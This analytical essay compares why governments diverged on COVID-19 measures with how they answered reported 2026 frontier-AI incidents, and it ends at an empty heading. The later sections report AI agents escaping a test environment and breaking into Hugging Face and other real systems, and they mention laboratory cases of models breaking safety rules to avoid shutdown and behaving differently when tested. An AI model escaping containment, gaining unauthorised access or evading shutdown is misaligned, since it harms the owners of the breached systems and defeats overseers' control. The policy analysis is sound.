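# Why Countries Diverged on COVID-19, and What It Shows About Coordinating on Frontier AI Risk

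## Two problems that need countries to act together

The virus SARS-CoV-2 causes the disease COVID-19. Doctors in Wuhan, China, documented the first cases in December 2019. On 11 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, declared a pandemic. By the end of that month nearly 200 countries and territories had reported cases, and any health ministry could read the others' figures.

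Governments faced the same virus with much the same data but chose different rules. Italy ordered a national lockdown on 9 March 2020, after 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths. India did so on 24 March with 434 cases and no deaths, and South Africa on 27 March with 927 cases and no deaths (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges in control of COVID-19*). *Policy choices and compliance behavior in pandemic times* (Calcagnini, Pavlinović Mršić and colleagues, 2023) compared case trends with the strictness of the rules at four dates between March 2020 and March 2021. Countries with similar infection rates, populations and geography, such as Sweden and Norway, often had very different policies, while countries with quite different infection rates had similar ones. Confirmed cases depend on how much a country tests, so differences in testing may explain some of the apparent similarity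 in infection rates, but hardly all of it.

Divergence here means that governments with similar information about the same risk choose different measures, or the same measures at different times. Governments diverged on COVID-19 in 2020, and again in 2026 when they responded differently to the same incidents involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whether the pandemic offers lessons for frontier AI depends on why governments diverged in 2020 and how similar the two problems are.

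### Why a week mattered

An epidemic grows exponentially when the number of new infections multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, and its doubling time measures how fast it grows. Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed cases in European countries, before strong measures, doubled every three days on average, with a range from 2.2 to 4.3 days. Early studies, which relied mostly on Chinese data, had estimated five to seven days. Over 24 days, an epidemic that doubles every six days grows 16-fold, while one that doubles every three days grows 256-fold.

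COVID-19 infections become visible only after a delay. Symptoms take about five days to appear, and in Britain patients who needed a hospital bed took about another five to reach one. From 13 March 2020 the UK tested people with symptoms only if they went on to need hospital care, so its case counts described the epidemic of nine or ten days before. That is long enough for infections to double three times, an eightfold rise, before a new measure can show in the figures. Deaths come later still, an average of 17.8 days after first symptoms, according to Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020) in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* adds six days for symptoms to appear, giving a lag of about 24 days from infection to death.

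A made-up country shows what the two facts do together. Suppose 200 people there catch the virus on day 0, and the daily number of new infections doubles every three days. On day 9 it is 1,600. On day 24 it is 51,200. Verity and colleagues estimated that 0.66% of all infected people in China died, so one or two of the original 200 will die, on average on day 24. A minister who waits for deaths is then looking at the trace of an epidemic that has since grown 256-fold. (The true gap is somewhat narrower, because some patients die sooner than the average, and they come from the later and larger groups. The minister would probably see a handful of deaths that day.)

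If the government stops most contact on day 17 instead of day 24, it acts when about 10,200 people catch the virus each day, a fifth of the number a week later. An order on day 24 cannot undo the infections of the week before.

Estimates for real countries are lower than fivefold, partly because people had begun to keep their distance before the law required it. England's lockdown began on 23 March 2020. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* puts first-wave deaths at 48,600 and estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut them to 25,600, with a plausible range from 15,900 to 38,400. A lockdown one week later would have raised them to 132,800. That is 84,000 more deaths, compared with 23,000 fewer from locking down a week earlier, an asymmetry typical of exponential growth. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry,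 also gives a figure of about 23,000 in its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. A second model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, yields 34,000 fewer deaths, but it assumes that voluntary distancing would also have started earlier. For Italy, *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* gives a 44% reduction for a lockdown one week earlier.

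All of these are simulations that assume people would have obeyed an order a week earlier, with fewer deaths in the news, about as well as they obeyed the real one. Nobody can check that assumption. An earlier lockdown could also have left more people susceptible to infection in a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures had also come earlier. Even so, the direction of the effect is secure, and the effect is large in every model.

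### The measures, and how to compare their results

Until vaccines arrived, governments had few tools except non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are measures against infection other than drugs or vaccines, such as closing schools, limiting gatherings, requiring masks and ordering people to stay at home. The UK was the first country to approve a vaccine, in December 2020. Researchers usually compare packages of NPIs using the stringency index, an Oxford University score from 0 to 100 for how strict a government's containment rules were on a given day.

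NPIs work by lowering the number of people to whom each infected person passes the virus. In a population with no immunity and no controls, that number is called R₀. If R₀ is 2, the epidemic stops growing once measures prevent half of all transmission; if it is 4, they must prevent three quarters. Which measures can achieve this also depends on when infected people spread the virus. Pellis and colleagues compare two cases. If R₀ is 4 and the virus spreads only after symptoms start, it is enough that sick people stay at home. If R₀ is 2 but the virus spreads mostly before symptoms, a government without very good testing may have to quarantine healthy people, even though it needs to prevent a smaller share of transmission. How much spread came before symptoms was among the least certain facts of early 2020, so governments could conclude from the shared data that they had to hurry without knowing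 which measures to take.

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor measure of how well countries did. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that health systems generally record the disease as a cause of death only after a positive test, so countries with few tests reported few deaths. Doctors in different countries also applied different rules for naming the cause, and in some places politics seems to have held the count down. Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on tests or judgements about causes. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths for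 the same two years.

Countries are best compared by their excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, which statisticians call the P-score. If a country expects 100 deaths and has 140, its P-score is 40%. Iran and Germany each had about 83 million people in 2019, but Germany, with many more old people, had almost two and a half times as many deaths in an ordinary year. An excess of 100,000 deaths would be the same rate per head in both countries but a much larger percentage increase in Iran. Peru's P-score for the two years was 97%, meaning it had nearly twice as many deaths as expected.

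Excess mortality is sensitive to how expected deaths are estimated. Msemburi and colleagues first calculated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany, then found that their adjustment of earlier years' figures and their trend line had made expected deaths too low. They revised the estimate to 122,000, though the count of actual deaths had not changed. Only 100 countries had complete monthly figures, and the estimate for India, 4.74 million, could be as low as 3.31 million or as high as 6.45 million. Excess mortality supports broad contrasts between countries but is too imprecise to rank those that differ by only a point or two. It also reflects age, poverty and luck as well as policy.

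### Frontier AI and what could go wrong with it

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text, images and other data, and can do many different tasks, from translating a letter to writing software. Many now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

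Few organisations can pay that. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), set up by the UN General Assembly, counted 59 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms made 91% of them. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek therefore make many of the testing and release decisions that a public regulator would make for a new drug. Most governments cannot examine the models themselves, whereas every country had its own COVID-19 outbreak to study.

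Serious risks from these models fall into three main kinds.

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, chiefly through cyberattacks, fraud and, potentially, biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The UN panel reports that in the spring of 2026 a preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People can use this ability to repair software or to break into it.

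Accidents are failures nobody intended, such as when a model invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives dangerous advice. They matter more with agents, since an agent may act on the mistake before a person notices.

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Drawing on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for this, though they were improving in relevant ones. In July the UN panel reported growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions, and laboratory cases in which systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down.

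Specialists disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The audience at the Harvard event the paper studied gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion, which mostly reflects who attends such events. Selection is also a problem in surveys of professionals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that people who volunteer for AI risk surveys may worry more than their colleagues, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than do superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

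Better surveys would not close the gap, which comes from missing evidence and differing beliefs about AI. By early March 2020, published estimates of the share of people infected with the virus who die ranged from 0.2% to 1.6%, but every week brought more cases with which to narrow the range. There are no past cases of a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI. Tests of the models are a weak substitute, since some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in it, and developers hold much of the relevant data. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public debates between experts, finds that the speakers mostly agreed on which outcomes would be bad, and traces their dispute over catastrophic risk mainly to beliefs about causes and about how AI will develop. For instance, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and his opponents disagreed about whether many well-behaved AI systems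 could contain the damage from a bad one. Policymakers therefore face what both international reports call an evidence dilemma: acting early may be a serious mistake, and waiting for clear evidence may be too late.

### Same rules, coordination, shared information

Both problems cross borders. A country that suppresses the virus can import it again on the next flight. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back. Governments therefore have a reason to act together, which can mean three different things.

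Uniformity means governments adopt identical rules. Coordination means each government considers what the others are doing and how its own choice affects them when deciding. Information sharing means governments give one another data, samples or test results, and each remains free to use them as it likes.

Any of these can occur without the others. India and Italy both imposed national lockdowns in March 2020, at very different stages of their epidemics, but their similar rules were not evidence of a joint plan. Two neighbours might coordinate by adopting different rules, with the one whose hospitals are full closing its schools while the other keeps its schools open and takes some of the patients. The *International AI Safety Report* is a clear case of sharing on its own. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it, but it recommends no policy, and the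 UN panel describes those countries' AI rules as still fragmented and in places contradictory.

The UK faced a smaller version of the same problem, with four governments responding to one emergency in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In the autumn of 2020, Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that season, while England imposed weak restrictions and went into a second lockdown on 5 November. But the differences between the four governments' rules also made it hard for the public to know which ones applied. For the next emergency, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the four governments align their policies where that is desirable and explain their differences where they are necessary. By that standard, divergence is a failure only when a government ignores the effect on its neighbours or cannot give a reason for it.

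The main question is which causes of governments' divergence over COVID-19 also apply to frontier AI, and how much room they leave for coordination. The possible causes are incomplete evidence, different thresholds for action, trust, institutional capacity, party politics, international reporting rules, and bargaining over vaccines. The discussion of each begins with the pandemic evidence, including what researchers measured, in how many countries, how large the effect was, and whether the study design can distinguish causation from coincidence. It then identifies the condition that made the mechanism work in 2020 and considers whether that condition holds for AI. For example, a mechanism that depended on the daily behaviour of millions of people may have little effect where a few companies make the decisions. Each discussion concludes that the mechanism transfers to AI, transfers under a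 stated condition, or does not transfer.

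## When COVID policies matched and when they split

Governments' COVID rules were most alike in March 2020 and diverged over the following months. Researchers know the timing because a team at Oxford University recorded the rules in force each day in nearly every country.

### How the Oxford tracker scores a country

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker covers 185 countries and territories from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022. More than 1,500 trained volunteers read government websites and news reports and scored each policy on a short scale (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023, *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*). For schools, 0 means they run much as they did before the pandemic; 1 means all levels still meet in person but with substantial safety rules, or the government only recommends closing; 2 means some levels close; and 3 means all levels close.

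The stringency index combines nine such scales: schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, staying at home, movement within the country, international travel and public information campaigns. In the formula Hale, Angrist and colleagues give in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, a nationwide rule scores 100 × v/N, where v is the recorded level and N is the top of the scale, and a rule that covers only part of the country scores 100 × (v − 0.5)/N. Closing every school in a country scores 100 on the school scale, and closing every school in a single region scores 83. The index is the plain average of the nine scores.

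A recommendation also earns one point on six of the nine scales. A government that recommended all six measures nationwide, ran a national information campaign and ordered nothing would score about 39 out of 100, the same as one that completely closed its schools and borders, banned public events and ran a weak information campaign.

The tracker does not measure enforcement or compliance. In spring 2020 the UK and France scored the same on the stay-at-home scale, although French residents had to fill in a form before leaving the house and British residents did not. Where rules varied within a country, the volunteers recorded the strictest, so a large country with one city in lockdown can look almost as strict as one that has locked down everywhere. The stringency index also omits masks, testing and contact tracing, so it would understate a response built on testing, such as South Korea's.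 The same team's broader Containment and Health Index includes them.

Within a single country, the Oxford index and that of a second database, CoronaNet, have an average correlation of 0.85. Across countries the correlation is only 0.275. Hale and colleagues attribute this to CoronaNet's method, which scores a government relative to what others are doing at the time. For example, the United States closed its primary schools a few weeks before Nigeria did and scores a full standard deviation higher on CoronaNet for a similar act. Whichever method is better, a country's score is a good guide to when its government tightened or loosened the rules, but a weaker guide to whether it was stricter than another government. The Oxford team also warns against interpreting differences of a few points.

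### Two weeks in March 2020

Nearly all of 183 countries passed 50 on the Containment and Health Index within the same two weeks in mid-March 2020. Most did so before their tenth COVID-19 death, and many before their tenth recorded case. Hale and colleagues call this a "copycat effect", in which policymakers who had little to go on except news from China and northern Italy adopted similar measures at the same time. Counting from each country's hundredth case, Europe and East Asia, where the virus struck first, were often slower than the rest of the world to move from recommending measures to requiring them.

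*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether governments were copying one another. It covered 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 15 January and 30 March 2020. For each country, it counted the days from the first reported case until each of five measures took effect nationwide: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running a public information campaign. The data included 138 adoptions. Four of the five measures reached almost 80% of the countries within two weeks.

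Their statistical model estimates the chance that a country without a measure adopts it on a given day, and how much each factor multiplies that chance (the hazard ratio). Each other country in the same region that had already adopted the measure multiplied the chance by 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54), after adjusting for the country's death rate, wealth, inequality, hospital beds, age structure and population density. The country's own death rate was a poor predictor. Its estimate was very uncertain and, if anything, pointed towards slower adoption. Using confirmed cases instead of deaths did not change the main results.

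Each extra point on a 100-point scale of electoral democracy lowered the daily chance of adoption by about 6%, though the interval, 0.1% to 12%, only just excludes no effect. More democratic countries also followed their neighbours more closely. The study's estimates imply that one more adopter in the region raised the daily chance by roughly 10% in a country with a democracy score of 65, and by roughly 50% in one with a score of 90.

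Sebhatu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that countries were all just reacting to the same bad news. Adding a variable for the WHO's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March left their main results unchanged. Adoptions in a country's own region also predicted its behaviour better than adoptions in the whole OECD, which would be odd if global news were the only cause.

These answers do not fully resolve the problem, because neighbours also share travellers and therefore outbreaks. Official figures in March 2020 lagged infections by a week or more, so a neighbour's closure may have been the best available forecast. A minister who followed it for that reason was learning from evidence, and the study leaves separating such learning from copying for appearance's sake to later work. *The value conflict between freedom and security* adds that school closures were already in national pandemic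 plans, so countries could adopt them independently. Border closures were not in the plans. Imitation explains some of the March cluster, but nobody has shown how much.

Copying other countries' policies was not necessarily a mistake. Infections were doubling every few days, so a government that could not tell how far the virus had spread had reason to risk locking down too early. Sebhatu and colleagues worry, however, that some countries locked down sooner than they needed to and used up public patience.

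### Elimination, suppression and mitigation

As countries reopened in the summer of 2020, their aims came apart. Epidemiologists distinguish three.

Elimination means ending spread inside the country and then keeping the virus out. New Zealand locked down on 25 March 2020 with about 200 known cases, lifted almost all its domestic rules on 8 June, and kept its border closed. China pursued elimination until December 2022.

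Suppression means keeping infections low, by holding the number of people each infected person infects below one, without insisting on zero.

Mitigation means accepting that the virus will spread, but slowing it enough for hospitals to cope and protecting the people most at risk. Among rich countries, Sweden came closest to this in spring 2020. It imposed no lockdown, kept schools open for children up to 16, and stopped tracing contacts once the virus was spreading widely, according to *Comparative analysis of state-level policy responses in global health governance* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

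Few governments kept to one aim. Many imposed strict restrictions when hospitals filled, as suppression requires, and then let cases rise again. Hale and colleagues therefore sort countries into only two groups. "Zero COVID" countries, most common in East Asia and the Pacific, combined strict lockdowns with travel controls and heavy testing. The second group, more common in Europe, Africa and the Americas, tried to reduce the spread of the virus while staying open, and tightened and eased restrictions with each wave.

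The two camps grew further apart over time in when they issued stay-at-home orders. In countries that averaged 100 or fewer new cases a day, governments issued each new order at a lower level of infection than the one before. In countries with more than 100, they waited longer each time. The 100-case threshold is a raw count, so small countries fall in the low group almost regardless of policy, and strict rules themselves keep a country there. The pattern therefore describes the split well but cannot establish that a government's strategy caused it.

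The burden of restrictions also differed between the camps. Countries in East Asia and the Pacific spent fewer days than other regions at a stringency score of 80 or more, but many more days under international travel controls. Elsewhere, reopening was often temporary. By the end of 2020, about 80% of countries had relaxed their workplace rules, and 40% of all countries had since tightened them again.

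### Schools, masks and vaccine passes

Governments often used the same word for different measures. In the first months, India locked down the whole country, while Nigeria locked down only its worst-affected areas. The US federal government asked for 15 days of voluntary restraint, and the states then issued their own orders, starting with California on 19 March and New York on 22 March. Over the three years, countries in the Americas and South Asia had the most days of school closure.

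Mask policies differed widely at first and later converged. Only a minority of governments adopted mask measures early on, and the Oxford team did not add masks to its coding scheme until October 2020. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended masks in public on 3 April 2020. *Challenges encountered in comparing international policy responses to COVID-19 and their effects* (Riley, Xie and Khurshid, 2021) lists other governments' policies that spring. Lombardy, in northern Italy, made masks compulsory outdoors from 6 April. Some Brazilian cities required them in public from 22 April, and Belgium required them on public transport for everyone over 12 from 4 May. Sweden advised them only in health care and care for the elderly. Mask rules later spread almost everywhere, which Hale and colleagues attribute largely to growing evidence that the virus travels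 through the air in fine particles.

Many countries adopted different rules for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but the size of the difference varied widely. Israel introduced a "Green Pass" in March 2021 that gave people with two doses more freedom, and by August 2022 about 140 countries had at some point treated the two groups differently. Across those countries, the stringency index in 2022 was on average only 6.92 points higher for unvaccinated people than for vaccinated people. The gap reached 51.85 points in France, because people needed a pass for long-distance trains, cinemas, bars and some shops. It reached 50 in Germany, although a recent recovery or a negative test could also get people into some places. Austria even ordered unvaccinated people to stay home in November 2021.

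Compulsory vaccination varied as much. In an earlier edition of the tracker paper, Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2022) counted 75 countries with some form of mandate. Indonesia, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan required all adults to be vaccinated, and Ecuador required it for everyone over five. Most of the others, including Poland, Pakistan and New Zealand, required it only for people in certain jobs or at high medical risk.

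### Four groups of countries

Comparing one rule at a time can miss a country's overall strategy. In *The global response to the pandemic*, Gauffin, Östergren and Cederström (2025) looked for such strategies without defining them in advance. They used Oxford data on 16 containment, economic support and health policies, following 177 countries for 1,000 days from each one's first reported case. They then grouped countries by how these policies changed over time, using k-means clustering, which sorts countries into a chosen number of groups so that each is as close as possible to its group's average. They tried two to six groups and settled on four, using standard tests of when an extra group stops improving the fit.

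| Group | Main measures | Change over time | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional infectious disease control | Closures and limits on movement | Strict and sustained | 73% | China, India, United States, Indonesia, Pakistan |
| Public health-oriented | Income support, testing, tracing, vaccination, with shorter closures | Flexible | 10% | Most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand |
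| High stringency with gradual relaxation | Closures, with less economic and health support | Strict at first, then looser | 13% | Most of Africa, parts of Asia and South America |
| Reactive policies at a minimal level | Information campaigns and vaccination | Little until early 2022 | 4% | Tanzania, Belarus, Yemen, Afghanistan |

The public health-oriented countries were richer, had older populations, spent more on health and tested more. Countries in the two groups at the bottom of the table were poorer and had younger populations, which were perhaps at less risk from the virus.

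The groups do not match the three aims. China, which pursued elimination, is in the same group as the United States, which never did so nationally. New Zealand is grouped with most of Europe. The algorithm sorted countries by which measures they used and when, and governments can use similar measures for different aims.

The way the data were built may also explain part of the American result. The tracker records the strictest rule in force anywhere in a country, so a large federation looks strict whenever one of its states is. The Oxford team says this happens often in Brazil and the United States, and advises using state-level data for them. The group with 73% of the world's population contains the countries most exposed to this distortion.

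Clustering also divides countries into groups whether or not there are real gaps between them. Gauffin and colleagues say their categories are too imprecise to predict a country's response from its wealth or political system, and they did not test which group had better health outcomes. The study is good evidence that strategies differed in type and timing as well as strictness, but weaker evidence for where the borders between the four groups lie.

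### Why similar rules do not prove coordination

Riley and colleagues tried to compare the policies of the 20 countries with the most confirmed cases on 1 June 2020, but could not, and wrote about the obstacles instead. Sources differed on basic facts. The website Our World in Data listed 27 confirmed cases in China by 31 December 2019, while the WHO dated China's first case to 17 January 2020. Some countries reported the number of people tested and others the number of tests. Laws with the same name differed in content and enforcement, and in some countries political leaders interfered with the data.

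Reviewers who reduce policies to a checklist can hide the differences they set out to study. In a table in their review, Tang and colleagues list the United States, Sweden, India and Nigeria as having issued stay-at-home orders, but they write in the text that Sweden had no lockdown and that the American one was voluntary.

The same rule can also have different effects in different countries. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, studied the first wave in 40 countries and found that measures worked better in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France. Two governments that wanted the same result might therefore have needed different rules.

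A list of policies is therefore weak evidence of whether governments coordinated. The governments that copied their neighbours in March 2020 ended up with matching rules, but nothing in the adoption data shows that they considered how their own choices affected anyone else. Later, two neighbours with different rules may have ignored each other or agreed to differ, and the stringency index would look the same in both cases. A count of countries with similar AI laws has the same weakness. To find coordination, a researcher has to look at how governments made their decisions, such as whether one warned another before acting, whether they had agreed in advance what would trigger a measure, or whether either changed a rule because it was harming the other.

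## How governments answered the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at one company and broke into another company's systems. By September, three more developers had disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests. All governments could read the same disclosures, but by the end of November their responses ranged from calling for a new international institution to wanting to leave AI alone.

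### What happened that summer

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment with limited internet access. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the models reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to find a solution to the test problem. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched that month, and the other was a more capable model it had not yet released. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the models also entered four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

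Hugging Face had described the attack about a week before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Hugging Face's staff had worked out that an autonomous agent carried out the whole attack, and they suspected a leading AI lab but did not know which one.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta confirmed a case of its own, which CNN reported in August, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. In each case the developer was running a test, and the systems its model entered turned out to be real.

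The parallel with early 2020 is limited because governments could study COVID-19 outbreaks at home, whereas the 2026 incidents all began inside four American companies. Most governments knew only what those companies chose to publish, but the United States, as their home country, could ask for more.

### The responses side by side

| Date in 2026 | Who | Response | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
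| 18 August | OpenAI | Discloses a two-week pause in some training of its newest models | OpenAI only |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Second pause, covering its most capable models | OpenAI only |
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nobody |
| Late September | US president | Wants AI left "exactly where it is" | Nobody |
| 9 November | Nine countries and a group of AI companies | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signatories, by promise only |
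| November | China | Tells the United States that AI should stay "always under human control" | Nobody |
| 30 November | United Kingdom | Proposes a Manchester Compact for its 2027 G20 presidency | Nobody yet |

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," which put him at one end of the range of government responses. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, Gold (2026) describes the White House and its allies as isolated in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. She contrasts Trump's position even with that of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

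American practice was stricter than the president's words. In June Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful models before release. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic had to withdraw two models that officials feared would help hackers. In an October analysis, the legal publication *Lawfare* notes that the order describes the reviews as voluntary and disclaims any licensing, but argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. These measures all came before the public knew of the Hugging Face breach, so they cannot count as a response to it.

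China signed neither of the autumn's two international statements, but its public language was more cautious than Washington's. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. This language goes well beyond leaving AI exactly where it is, though neither government has published anything that would commit it to what was said. In September, the two had also announced a bilateral AI dialogue with a channel for incidents.

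### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met on AI. The leaders cite the summer's events, in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) addresses its demands to three audiences.

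1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold, meaning an agreed level of ability that triggers a joint response.

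The third demand is the most ambitious and has the softest verb. The signatories do not commit to any of the three.

Reports differ on how many countries signed the Call. The launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, so any report of 22 countries has probably counted leaders instead. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other leaders came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The Call was still open to new signatures,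 so one country may have joined overnight.

France is not on the Finnish list, and Stanciuc names it among the absent powers, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. Confusion about whether France signed the Call for Control may come from the Paris Call, which France hosted in November. In its text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants credit the Call for Control with laying some of the groundwork, but that does not make them signatories.

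Who was absent matters more than how many took part, because most frontier models come from the United States and China. The leaders were therefore demanding mandatory testing mostly from companies that other governments regulate.

### Paris and Manchester

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and produced a second statement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Three of the six powers missing from the Call in September had therefore signed a statement by November. But only five of the Call's 20 countries appear on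 the Paris list, and some of the other 15 may not have been invited.

The Paris text goes further than the Call in one respect, because companies signed it too. The signatories include OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two parties to the July breach, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and to disclose known risks. They also agreed to support outside testing where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to the developer's judgement. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and joint work on classifying and reporting incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a standing mechanism for cooperation would help.

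The published versions differ by one word. The Canadian text names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities, and the French and Dutch texts add verification. Without verification, a country has to trust that its rivals are complying.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, nor Google and Meta, two of the four developers with a disclosed incident that summer.

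Britain's own proposal came on 30 November. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", as CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him. He wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, to win agreement on what he calls the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

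- people can intervene when AI goes wrong
- developers disclose risks and report incidents
- independent bodies check safety
- safeguards limit misuse

The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is to propose standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The latest British budget set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

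The guardrails resemble the first two demands of the Call. But Burnham is seeking agreement in the G20, which includes the United States and China. He will have to persuade both governments, whose support Stubb and Støre did not need, and he may have to give up some of the compact's content to do so. So far, no other government has agreed to the proposed compact.

### The developers stopped first

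OpenAI, whose models had caused the July breach, imposed the quickest restrictions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it reported that immediately after the incident it had halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

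OpenAI had a second reason for stopping, unrelated to Hugging Face. On 7 August it had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its own safety rules. It was acting on a threshold it had written down beforehand, and no two governments have yet agreed on such a threshold. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models consumed.

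The second pause came in September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) instead dates the pause from 20 September and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Either way, the company alone decided when to stop and restart training.

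OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also talked to staff about a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui thought agreement would be difficult. A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors who carry on, which limits how long its pause can last.

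### Does a shock bring governments together?

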